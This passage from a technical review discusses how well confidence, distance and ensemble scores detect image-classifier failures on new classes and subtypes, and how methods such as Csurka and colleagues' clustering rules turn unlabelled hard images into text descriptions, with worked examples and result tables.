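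Even these gains are overstated, because the metric uses the test images' labels to choose the best pair of cutoffs. In a separate check, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the cutoffs with one set of new classes and applied them to handwritten digits. The F1 score was 26.0, compared with 31.9 for cutoffs chosen on the digits themselves. Two cutoffs still did slightly better than one, but a developer who doesn't know what the new objects will look like can't set either well.

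### How well can a detector recognise new classes?

Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it could not tell dogs from cats. They argue that choosing better cutoffs would not fully solve the problem, because neither distance scores nor confidence scores measure whether an image comes from a different source. A distance score measures whether the image's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the model is uncertain between known labels.

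Li and colleagues first tested how well the features of four ImageNet-trained networks could separate familiar images from new ones. For each network, they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on embeddings of both kinds of image, with labels that no real detector has. The new images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes), Textures (pictures of surface patterns) and iNaturalist (photographs of species). If even the oracle confuses some new images with familiar ones, Li and colleagues treat the shortfall in its AUROC as *irreducible error* for every method that uses those features. However, a linear oracle only limits detectors that draw a flat boundary through the embedding space, and a curved boundary might do better. The oracle's score is still a generous upper limit for a detector trained without examples of the new images.

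Real distance scores fall well short of the oracle because they include many irrelevant features. Keeping only the directions in embedding space that worked best for a particular set of new images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A developer would therefore need examples of the new images in advance to choose the right directions.

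Li and colleagues tested confidence scores from 14 models on the same three sources. They set each cutoff so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar, and counted how many new images also passed. On average, 66.5% of new images passed with the maximum softmax probability, and over 60% passed with each of entropy, energy and the largest logit. In a collection of 900 familiar images and 100 from a new class, a detector using the maximum softmax probability would flag about 33 of the new images and 45 familiar ones. Most of the flagged images would therefore be familiar, and the detector would miss two thirds of the new ones.

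Many of the false alarms come from pictures with more than one valid label. A photograph of a desk can show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, and if each is a class, the model can reasonably split its probability between them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify such pictures in ImageNet, and found that uncertainty scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A hard set chosen by low confidence will therefore contain cluttered but familiar scenes, and some of the groups found in it may consist of ambiguous pictures.

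A model can also be about as confident on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones. Confidence scores did no better than chance at separating striped textures from familiar ImageNet pictures. In a smaller test, a network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

### Do ensembles, extra training data or larger models help?

One popular idea is to separate two kinds of uncertainty by using several models, or a probability distribution over one model's weights. The entropy of their average prediction splits into two parts:

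$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{average hesitation}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

If two models each give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy is 0.69, all of it from the models' individual uncertainty. If one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the total is the same, but 0.37 of it comes from disagreement between them. The hope is that ambiguous pictures will produce individual uncertainty and new objects will produce disagreement.

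Li and colleagues object that disagreement among models measures a shortage of training data, not the novelty of an image. With unlimited data on the known classes, the models would all agree, yet new classes would still exist. They tested this on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a distribution over the weights of its final layer. As they added training data, detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model. This supports their argument for that method, but they did not train a full ensemble in this experiment.

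Another remedy, *outlier exposure*, adds unrelated images to the training set and penalises the model for being confident about them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\ell\big(f(x'), u\big)$$

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, x′ is an unrelated image, u gives every class the same probability, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty improved detection for most sets of new classes but not for handwritten digits, probably because the digits were too unlike the added images. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in changed conditions, such as corrupted images or pictures from another collection. Accuracy could also fall on new subtypes, which the model should label rather than reject.

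A developer could instead add "unknown" as an extra class, but in an experiment by Li and colleagues this worked only for objects similar to the "unknown" training examples. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

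Combining a distance score with a confidence score helped on Textures but did not clearly help on the other two sources. Using larger models improved results more consistently. On ImageNet-OOD, the share of new images that were mistaken for familiar ones fell from 77.4% for ResNet-50 to 56.2% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest model tested. But even the oracle had an irreducible error of over 5% with that model, and the best practical detector did worse.

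Part of the apparent benefit of scale can come from models having already learned the "new" classes. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD's images come from, were much better at detection on ImageNet-OOD, but their accuracy on familiar classes hardly changed.

### Confidence on new subtypes

The results from Li and colleagues concern new classes. A search for errors might still succeed on new subtypes if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared many ways of predicting errors on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen subtypes and new classes. No published method beat plain softmax confidence across all four, and softmax confidence was at or near the top on every kind of change except new classes.

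Even the best available signal can be a poor one. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognise broad classes and tested them on subtypes absent from training. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, in percent. The last column shows how many points the network's confidence fell when blur, noise and similar damage to familiar images reduced its accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did.

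| Task | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unseen | Confidence lost to image damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 classes | 91.0 | 60.7 | 93.4 | 82.3 | 18.6 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 93.4 | 84.4 | 19.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 88.1 | 71.8 | 23.1 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 76.2 | 63.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 8.3 |

On Living-17, accuracy fell by 32 points but confidence fell by only 9, about half as much as it did under image damage. The drift towards a constant guess that Kang and colleagues describe therefore occurs here, but only weakly. Photographs of unseen subtypes are still clear, and the model's confidence reacts more to poor image quality than to an unfamiliar kind of dog.

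Confidence also became worse at separating wrong predictions from right ones. Its AUROC for this fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on most of the tasks and by 0.05 on iNaturalist, where accuracy also fell less. Rescaling the confidences can't fix this because it doesn't change their order. Su and colleagues trained these networks from scratch. Starting from a pretrained network reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

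### Ranking groups instead of images

A search for failure regions can find groups of images worth examining without judging every image correctly, because a group's average score varies less than a single image's. Suppose confidence typically varies by 20 points from image to image, and an unseen subtype lowers it by 9. That drop is hard to detect in one image, but the average over 100 images varies by only about 2 points, so the drop is easy to spot there.

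This is the best argument for using imperfect signals, and results from Su and colleagues partly support it. In all 22 combinations of network and dataset that they report, average confidence was lower on unseen subtypes than on familiar ones. Santurkar and colleagues also report that the drop in accuracy on unseen subtypes varied widely between the broad classes of BREEDS, although accuracy on familiar subtypes was fairly uniform.

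Averaging a model's confidence over a group of images removes random scatter but not a bias the images share. If the model confidently labels nearly every white dog "cat", the group's average confidence will be high however many white dogs it contains. A group of cluttered but familiar scenes, on which the model is less confident, may then rank as more suspicious than the white dogs.

Research on estimating accuracy from unlabelled images tests a version of the argument. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 scores computed over whole test sets. One of them assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does:

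$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}_{\text{new}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{familiar}} - \big(\overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{familiar}} - \overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{new}}\big)$$

With the Living-17 figures above, this gives an estimated accuracy of 89.2 − (93.4 − 84.4) = 80.2%, but the true accuracy was 56.8%. The estimate is correctly lower for the unseen subtypes than for the familiar ones, but it is still 23.4 percentage points too high.

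As a way of ranking test sets, average confidence did much better. Deng and colleagues measured how closely each score tracked true accuracy using R², where 1 means that a straight line predicts it perfectly. Average confidence reached 0.863 across all their settings, but only 0.533 for one network on bird species. The best score was the *nuclear norm*, at 0.984. It takes the table of predicted probabilities, with one row per image and one column per class, and adds up its singular values, which measure how much independent variation the table contains:

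$$s_{\text{nuc}} = \frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

Here P is the table, n is the number of images and k is the number of classes. With two images and two classes, the score is 1 if the model confidently gives the images different labels, 0.71 if it confidently gives both the same label, and 0.5 if it gives every class a probability of 0.5. The score is therefore higher when predictions are confident and cover many classes.

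The nuclear norm rewards varied predictions, which makes it a poor fit for failure regions. A group of Dalmatians should all get the same label, so even perfect predictions would have a low nuclear norm. Similarly, Deng and colleagues found that scores that reward variety became less reliable on test sets where some classes were much more common than others, while average confidence still tracked accuracy. Average confidence is probably the safer choice for comparing groups of similar images.

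Most of their test sets also contained artificially damaged images, and none contained new classes. Confidence falls furthest for a given loss of accuracy when images are damaged, so high R² values on those test sets may not carry over to new subtypes. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) includes the BREEDS tasks but builds them from ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted images, so its results probably mix the effects of image damage and new subtypes.

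### Comparing a classifier with a less biased version

All of these estimates depend on the model under test. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that this dependence makes them unreliable when the data change, because the model's predictions are biased. It adds guidance from a large general-purpose model. In *DECIDER*, Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues apply a similar idea to individual images. They build a second classifier that should rely less on shortcuts, and they treat disagreement with the original as a sign of failure.

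The language model GPT-3 first lists visible attributes of each class, such as "whiskers" and "pointy ears" for cats, and CLIP's text encoder turns these into embeddings. The second classifier takes features from an early layer of the original network and learns to place each image in CLIP's shared image-text space. Its score for a class is the average or maximum similarity between the image and that class's attributes. It trains on labelled images, with extra weight on those it gets wrong.

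At test time no labels are necessary. If p is the original classifier's prediction and q the second one's, the disagreement is their cross-entropy:

$$s(x) = -\sum_{c} p_c(x) \log q_c(x)$$

Suppose the original model gives a white dog a 95% probability of being a cat. If the second classifier gives "cat" only 10%, the disagreement score is 2.19. If the second classifier also gives 95%, the score is 0.20. The score also rises when the original model is less certain, even if the two classifiers agree, so it partly overlaps with entropy. The cutoff is set using labelled familiar images, so that the share of predictions accepted matches the model's accuracy.

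Subramanyam and colleagues measured success with Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect error detection and 0 is no better than chance. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, DECIDER scored 0.529 and the best rival 0.514. The gap was much wider where the training data were skewed. With about 20,000 dog images and 6,000 cat images in the training set, DECIDER scored 0.553 against 0.343. On Waterbirds, where land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water, it caught 61% of the errors, compared with 49% for entropy. DECIDER also beat the disagreement between five copies of the original network on both skewed datasets, as one would expect if the copies shared the same shortcut.

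The method depends on accurate attribute lists. On Waterbirds, adding five attributes from the wrong class lowered the correlation from 0.45 to 0.34, and removing five correct ones lowered it to 0.33, both still above entropy's 0.28. Using CLIP directly as the second classifier gave poor results. Subramanyam and colleagues attribute this to differences between CLIP's features and those of the original network, which make disagreement a poor predictor of the original's errors.

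DECIDER can also suggest why a particular prediction failed. It adjusts the weight of each attribute until the second classifier's output matches the original's. For example, if the original labels a cat "dog", and reducing the weight of "thin whiskers" makes the second classifier do the same, the original may not have used the whiskers. This evidence is indirect because the adjustment takes place in the second classifier.

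The tests covered shortcuts, unequal class sizes, image corruption, and changes of style, such as sketches. They included no new classes, and the paper explicitly excludes cases where the defining attributes of a class change. This rules out some new subtypes, such as a hairless cat if "fur" is on the list for cats. The method might work for a Dalmatian, which has a dog's usual snout and tail. For a new class, both classifiers can only output labels from the same list of wrong answers, and they may well output the same one.

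## How are unlabelled hard images turned into descriptions?

A confidence score can rank street photographs by how certain the model is about them, but someone still has to work out what the uncertain ones have in common. Csurka and colleagues automate this step. Their method takes the tested model, a set of unlabelled images and a list of candidate sentences, such as "An image taken at night", and returns the sentences that seem to describe where the model does badly.

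### When does a sentence describe a failure?

Let ω_avg be the model's average performance on all the images, and ω_s its average on the images that sentence s fits. The sentence describes a failure if

$$\omega_s < \omega_{\text{avg}} - \beta$$

Performance means accuracy for classification and, for segmentation, usually *mean intersection over union*, which measures how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones. The margin β sets how serious a weakness must be to count, and defaults to 0.2 times the standard deviation of performance across images.

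In the earlier example, the model is right on 87.5% of 1,000 images. Scoring each image 1 or 0 gives a standard deviation of about 0.33, so β is 6.6 percentage points and the cutoff is 80.9%. "A photo of a Dalmatian" meets the definition if accuracy on Dalmatians is 20%, well below the cutoff, but "A photo of a dog on grass" does not if accuracy on those pictures is 84%. If most of those dogs were Dalmatians, though, the second description would also meet the definition, without naming the cause of the errors. The definition sets no minimum number of images, so a description that fits a single misclassified photograph counts.

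Checking the inequality requires labels, so Csurka and colleagues use it only to evaluate the output after the search. The search has to rely on confidence and the shared image-text space.

### From a collection of images to clusters

The method first computes the entropy of the model's output for each image. Images more than 0.2 standard deviations above the mean entropy form the hard set, and those more than 0.2 standard deviations below it form the easy set. The method does not use the rest, which it labels neutral.

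This neutral band is narrow. If the entropies followed a bell curve, it would contain about 16% of the images and the hard set would contain about 42%. The hard set is therefore closer to the less certain half of the collection than to a shortlist of probable errors, and a good model may be right about most of its images. A developer who has labels can instead split the images by the model's actual performance and leave the later steps unchanged.

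Next, OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, turns every image into an embedding. A clustering algorithm then divides the hard set and the easy set separately into 15 clusters each, or 5 each when Csurka and colleagues examine one class at a time. The algorithm starts with each image as its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. Each final cluster's prototype is the average of its embeddings.

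The method does not use the tested model after the split. It groups the images with OpenCLIP, so a cluster reflects what the images look like, not why the tested model struggles with them. For example, a cluster of market streets could contain some images that are hard because of rickshaws and others that are hard because of glare. The advantage of leaving the tested model out of this stage is that the method works for any vision task that provides a confidence score for each image.

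The third step computes the *cosine similarity* between every prototype c and every sentence embedding s:

$$v = \frac{c \cdot s}{\lVert c \rVert\,\lVert s \rVert}$$

Similarities between images and sentences are low even for good matches because of the gap between the two in the shared space. The average in Csurka and colleagues' data was about 0.17, so they treat a sentence as fitting a cluster if its similarity to the cluster exceeds a threshold τ of 0.25.

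### Four rules for choosing sentences

The simplest rule, *TopS*, keeps the sentences most similar to the hard prototype. These usually describe the cluster well, but they may describe the easy images just as well. For example, nearly every cluster of street scenes matches "vehicle", so that description doesn't help a developer understand why some of the scenes are hard.

The other three rules therefore contrast each hard cluster with the easy cluster whose prototype is nearest. Two neighbouring clusters should have similar content, so a property found only in the hard one is a better candidate for the cause. Clustering makes this close comparison possible. When Csurka and colleagues instead contrasted the whole hard set with the whole easy set, the results were very poor.

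The following invented example has one hard cluster and its nearest easy cluster, with τ set to 0.25. Each rule keeps two sentences instead of the default three.

| Sentence | Similarity to hard prototype | Similarity to easy prototype | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Vehicle | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Night | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Traffic lights | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

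| Rule | How it chooses | Sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| TopS | Highest similarity to the hard prototype | Tunnel, vehicle |
| SetDiff | Removes sentences that fit the easy cluster, then takes the highest similarity to the hard prototype | Tunnel, traffic lights |
| PDiff | Largest difference between the two similarities | Tunnel, traffic lights |
| FPDiff | Largest difference, but only among sentences that fit the hard cluster | Tunnel, night |

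SetDiff removes "vehicle" and "night" because their similarities to the easy prototype, 0.31 and 0.26, are above τ. Only two sentences remain, so it keeps both, including "traffic lights". PDiff chooses the same pair because their differences, 0.15 and 0.08, are the two largest.

Neither choice of "traffic lights" is convincing. A similarity of 0.18 is about average for any image and any sentence, so the hard pictures probably don't show many traffic lights. The sentence scores well only because it fits the easy pictures even less. FPDiff, short for "filtered PDiff", guards against this by keeping only sentences whose similarity to the hard prototype is above τ. Three sentences pass, and "night" has the second-largest difference among them.

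SetDiff and PDiff can disagree. Suppose the list also included "rain", with similarities of 0.27 and 0.24. SetDiff would rank it above "traffic lights", because 0.24 is just below τ and 0.27 is higher than 0.18. PDiff would still rank "traffic lights" higher, because the difference for "rain" is only 0.03. A small change in τ can therefore change SetDiff's output but not PDiff's, which doesn't use τ.

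The final step pools the sentences from all the hard clusters into one list. With 15 clusters and three sentences each, the list has 45 entries, or fewer if clusters share a sentence. A developer can then sort the images in a cluster by their similarity to a chosen sentence and look at the best matches first.

### When easy images share the problem

Contrasting a hard cluster with the nearest easy one assumes that the easy cluster lacks the cause of failure. Csurka and colleagues found an exception when they tested a segmentation model on ACDC, which contains driving pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The model was trained on Cityscapes, whose pictures show clear daytime weather. It performed worse at night, and TopS returned the sentences for night and evening. The three contrasting rules missed those sentences because the closest easy clusters also contained night pictures.

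These rules often returned fog or rain instead. Both described the pictures accurately, but the model's performance in fog and rain wasn't far enough below average to meet the margin.

Splitting the pictures by entropy caused part of the problem. When Csurka and colleagues split them by true segmentation quality instead, the contrasting rules recovered "night", "evening" and "dusk", but missed some sentences they had found with the entropy split, such as those about road barriers and motion blur.

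The same weakness should make confident errors on unseen categories especially harmful, because they can hide the uncertain ones. In the earlier example, 60 of the 80 misclassified Dalmatians fell into the easy set. If these 60 and the 20 uncertain ones each formed a cluster, the confident cluster would be the nearest easy neighbour of the uncertain one, and "Dalmatian" would be almost equally similar to both. The contrasting rules would then remove "Dalmatian", the correct description. TopS would probably still return it if the list included it, so a developer may want to read the TopS output alongside that of a contrasting rule.

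Look-alikes cause a related problem. Csurka and colleagues examined errors in ImageNet's "acoustic guitar" class, where some hard clusters contained electric guitars and banjos that the model had labelled as acoustic guitars. The same sentences ranked highly for these clusters and for the easy ones, because CLIP has trouble distinguishing similar classes. Searching for an unseen breed or species depends on this kind of distinction.

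### Where the candidate sentences come from

Even a good selection rule can return only sentences already on the list. Csurka and colleagues built their lists in three ways.

For driving scenes, 148 sentences were written by hand, using templates that cover objects, road conditions, weather and image quality. The list included rickshaws and animals on the road, so it could name some objects missing from the Cityscapes classes. But the writer has to think of each possibility in advance, which makes the method closer to checking for problems a developer already suspects than to an open-ended search.

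Descriptions can also come from existing annotations. The driving dataset WildDash 2 has annotations for 81 classes, and Csurka and colleagues turned 74 of them into sentences of the form "An image showing a …". These sentences can name objects missing from the tested model's training data if someone has already annotated them. Because they consist mainly of class names, they cannot describe darkness or blur. For NICO++, a collection of animals, plants and vehicles in different settings, Csurka and colleagues wrote 130 sentences that combine an object with a setting, such as a cactus in the water, and so can describe a familiar object in an unfamiliar place.

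A language model can produce a much longer list of descriptions. GPT-3.5 generated 1,016 sentences about driving from a few templates, including most of the handwritten ones. It also produced nonsense such as "pajama weather" and many near-synonyms, among them "mesmerizing moonlight", "enigmatic night" and "miraculous midnight". Each cluster gets only three descriptions, so those three could take every place. A longer list is more likely to include an unseen category, but the developer has to remove duplicates and nonsense.

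Csurka and colleagues considered writing captions for all the target images and building the list from those. They judged that this would take too much work, because each new collection would need its own captions and the results would still contain many duplicates.

### Letting a model propose the differences

Captioning only a sample of the images takes less computation. VisDiff, a 2024 method, uses a *proposer* to suggest differences between two sets of images and a *ranker* to test the suggestions on the full sets. *RadDiff* (2026), which adapts the idea to medical scans, explains that the work is split because no existing model can reliably compare thousands of images at once. The proposer therefore samples 20 images from each set. In VisDiff, one model writes captions for them, and a language model reads the captions and lists possible differences.

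Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, use newer models that accept many images directly. They also compare individual objects instead of whole street scenes, where a difference in one vehicle is easy to miss. They cut out each object with some of its surroundings and draw a red box around the object. They locate objects using annotations or an existing detector, so an unfamiliar object that the detector overlooks would be left out of the comparison.

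The vision-language model Qwen3-VL then proposes ten differences in each of three rounds, with fresh samples of 20 objects per set. Another model, SigLIP 2, computes the similarity R between each proposal h and every image in both sets. The score of a proposal is an AUROC:

$$\text{score}(h) = P\big(R(x_A, h) > R(x_B, h)\big)$$

Here x_A is a random image from the target set and x_B is a random image from the reference set. A score of 0.5 means the description fits both sets equally well. To find failures with this method, a developer could use the hard images as the target set and the easy images as the reference set. Truetsch and colleagues split their images by annotation, search term or city, so their results measure how well the method describes differences rather than how well it finds failures.

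For pairs of image sets with a known difference, a language model compared the top-ranked description with the correct one, giving full credit for a match and half for a partial match. The average score was 0.73 for pictures from web searches and 0.56 for driving data with clean annotations, where even people found some differences hard to recognise. Captioning the images first gave similar scores (0.70 and 0.60), so newer models seem to have made that step unnecessary. Subtracting one set's average image embedding from the other's and asking a model to describe the result scored much lower (0.33 and 0.20).

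Rare properties remain difficult to describe. When Truetsch and colleagues diluted both sets with images that didn't show the difference, accuracy stayed fairly stable until these images made up about half of each set, then fell rapidly. Sampling explains part of this. If an unseen category makes up 2% of the hard set, a sample of 20 images has only a one-in-three chance of including an example, and three such samples together have a 70% chance. The ranker can only rank descriptions that the proposer has suggested. Truetsch and colleagues note that nuImages, a large driving dataset, has only 42 ambulances among 784,444 annotated vehicles. At that rate, 60 sampled vehicles would include an ambulance about 0.3% of the time.

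A rare property scores low even when the proposer finds it. If 10% of hard images show a rickshaw and no easy ones do, a perfect ranker scores "rickshaw" at only about 0.55. Some real differences score this low. When Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, they confirmed all of the top eight descriptions with annotations or outside statistics, although some scored only about 0.54. Five of the eight concerned construction work, which is a reason to test whether a model trained in Boston recognises construction workers, though the comparison alone doesn't show that it fails to.

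The ranker also protects against invented differences. Truetsch and colleagues gave a single model 100 images from each set and had it propose and rank the differences in one pass. When they shuffled the two sets together until no real difference remained, the model still output the original difference in 35% of cases. It had apparently detected two kinds of image and assigned one to each set. A confidence split that is mostly noise could produce equally plausible descriptions, so a developer should check any proposal against all the images.

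### Explaining each failure before grouping

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, reverse the usual order by writing explanations first and grouping them afterwards. Their data are recordings of robots and cars around a known failure, such as a crash or a dropped pot. A vision-language model writes a probable cause for each recording from its key frames, and a language model then sorts these explanations into named types. Because the result can depend on the prompt's wording, the method repeats the sorting with several rephrased prompts and merges the answers. Explanations that fit none of the types are outliers and may point to new kinds of failure.

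Grouping images by their explanations can put two pictures that look different in the same group, which is difficult when clustering by CLIP embeddings. However, the quality of the groups depends on the explanations. A language-model judge found that 76% of the explanations agreed with an expert's on simulated kitchen tasks, but 57% did on recordings of real robots. Gupta and colleagues also know that every recording shows a failure. An unlabelled hard set would include many images that the vision model got right, and the explaining model might well produce a plausible cause of failure for each.

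### Naming unfamiliar objects in single images

A description can also start from a single unfamiliar object. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* uses a CLIP model fine-tuned on Cityscapes to compare each part of an image with the names of the known classes, and computes the entropy of the match. It then outlines an unknown region, starting from the most uncertain 10% of pixels.

To name the unknown region, the method collects candidate words from an image-tagging model or a large dictionary. In the dictionary version, it compares each candidate with the known class names for every part of the picture, then chooses the candidate whose area best overlaps the unknown region. It then produces a final segmentation using the known names and the new one. Even a picture that shows nothing unusual has a most uncertain 10% of pixels, and this final step can still assign them to a known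 class.

On 60 road pictures with unusual objects, the similarity in meaning between the generated names and human labels was 0.69 with the tagging model, and 0.44 and 0.50 with the two dictionaries. Some dictionary names scored lower because they were more specific than the label, such as "Indian elephant" for "elephant". A developer could count the names over thousands of pictures to find common objects that are unfamiliar to the fine-tuned CLIP model, though these may differ from the objects another driving model gets wrong.

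*ADAM* (2025) relies more on context. A language model receives the names and positions of the known objects in a picture, along with CLIP's description of the unknown one, and suggests 50 possible labels. The system stores these labels with the object's image embedding. The surroundings may help identify a toaster in a kitchen, but they are probably less useful when an object is somewhere unusual, such as a sofa on a motorway.

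A name doesn't explain why the tested model is unsure. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) asked LLaMA 3.2, a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters, for that explanation. They described the classifier's training data to it and showed it an image on which the classifier had low confidence. In some tests they added a *counterfactual*, a similar image on which the classifier was confident. It serves the same purpose for one image as the nearest easy cluster does for a group.

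For simulated moon pictures containing astronauts or structures that were absent from training, LLaMA identified the cause of the classifier's uncertainty in 8% of cases without a counterfactual image and 21% to 28% with one. The classifier for German speed-limit signs was not trained on 20 km/h signs, and LLaMA identified this as the problem at most 2% of the time, with or without a counterfactual. It was much better at identifying pixelation. Newer models would probably do better, but unseen categories like the 20 km/h sign are harder to explain than damaged images because the picture looks normal and the explanation depends on knowing what the training data lacked. After fine-tuning on a few thousand images paired with correct explanations, LLaMA was right at least 95% of the time on both kinds of unseen object. But someone who already knows why the classifier is unsure has to provide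 those pairs.

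## Do the descriptions made without labels name real weaknesses?

Some of the descriptions name real weaknesses. When Csurka and colleagues tested their four selection rules on driving pictures, about half of the sentences each rule returned named a real weakness on one dataset. On two others, the share ranged from about a tenth to just over a third. These figures depend on the researchers' shaky method for deciding which sentences were true.

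### Four scores

Three of the four scores compare a method's output with S*, the set of candidate sentences that describe real failures. A sentence belongs to S* if performance on the images it fits is below average by more than the margin β.

Two of the scores look at one hard cluster at a time and are then averaged over all the clusters. The *hardness ratio* is the share of the cluster's sentences R_i that belong to S*:

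$$\text{HR}_i = \frac{|R_i \cap S^*|}{|R_i|}$$

The *coverage ratio* is the share of the cluster's images that a sentence fits, averaged over the cluster's sentences. It doesn't use S*. Suppose a rule describes a cluster of 20 images with "tunnel", "vehicle" and "night", which fit 8, 20 and 11 of them. The coverage ratio is (0.40 + 1.00 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.65. If only "tunnel" belongs to S*, the hardness ratio is 1/3. "Vehicle" raises the coverage without helping to explain the weakness, so high coverage alone is weak evidence that a description names a real one.

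The other two scores use R, the pooled list of sentences from all the clusters. The *true positive rate* is the share of S* that the method found. The *Jaccard index* also penalises wrong sentences:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{|R \cap S^*|}{|S^*|} \qquad J = \frac{|R \cap S^*|}{|R \cup S^*|}$$

If 4 sentences are truly hard and a method returns 6, including 3 of those 4, the true positive rate is 3/4 = 0.75. The two lists together contain 7 different sentences, so the Jaccard index is 3/7, or about 0.43.

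A developer reading the list would probably care most about a fifth number, the share P of returned sentences that are true. It follows from the other two:

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{J} - \frac{1}{\text{TPR}} + 1$$

In the example, 7/3 − 4/3 + 1 = 2, so P is 0.5, as it should be for 3 right answers out of 6.

### Results on driving pictures

Csurka and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt segmentation network on the clear daytime pictures of Cityscapes and ran it on three other datasets. WildDash 2 contains difficult road pictures from around the world, the India Driving Dataset (IDD) comes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts, and ACDC covers fog, rain, snow and night. The researchers used the entropy split and the 148 handwritten sentences. Each dataset had 15 hard clusters with three sentence slots each, for a total of 45 slots.

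The table gives the scores from Csurka and colleagues, with P calculated from them in the last column.

| Dataset | Rule | Hardness ratio | Coverage ratio | True positive rate | Jaccard index | Share of list that is true (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildDash 2 | TopS | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| | PDiff | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| | SetDiff | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
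| | FPDiff | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| IDD | TopS | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.03 | about 0.1 |
| | PDiff | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| | SetDiff | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| | FPDiff | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| ACDC | TopS | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| | PDiff | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| | SetDiff | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| | FPDiff | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

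The published fractions fit an S* of about 29 of the 148 sentences on WildDash 2, 25 on IDD and 20 on ACDC, so sentences drawn at random would be right 14% to 20% of the time. Every rule did far better than that on WildDash 2. On IDD and ACDC, the best rule was right a little more than twice as often as chance, and the worst was no better than chance or only slightly better.

No rule found more than half of the true weaknesses on any dataset. A developer reading one of these lists should expect it to be incomplete and many of its entries to be wrong.

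### Why no rule wins everywhere

On WildDash 2, FPDiff was best or tied for best on every score that concerns failure. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) describes that dataset as a collection of edge cases likely to break vision models, not a typical sample of roads. Pictures chosen for a hazard probably have one obvious thing wrong with them, which makes them easier to cluster and describe.

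On IDD, SetDiff did best and TopS failed almost completely, with a hardness ratio of 0.02, meaning that only about one of its 45 selections named a true weakness. Csurka and colleagues found the Indian clusters very mixed, so the sentences that fit them best describe things common throughout the images, such as vehicles, people and rickshaws. FPDiff has the same problem because it considers only sentences that fit the hard cluster well. SetDiff's sentences fit few of the images in their clusters, with a coverage ratio of 0.28, which Csurka and colleagues take to suggest that the method finds rarer causes.

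Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) reported in *IDD* that heavy shadows and low light can greatly degrade the predictions of a model trained on Cityscapes, which supports part of the Indian result. For the Indian data, S* includes "dusk" and "night", and all three contrasting rules found both. SetDiff also returned "shadows on the road", which is not in S*.

On ACDC, TopS had the highest hardness ratio and PDiff the highest true positive rate. TopS found "night" and "evening", which the contrasting rules missed because the easy set also contained night pictures. But judging by its scores, only about 15 different sentences filled TopS's 45 places, so a few true ones counted repeatedly towards its hardness ratio.

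Without labels, a developer can't compute the scores that would show which rule suits a new collection. Combining the output of several rules gives a longer list with more false entries.

### Results on classification

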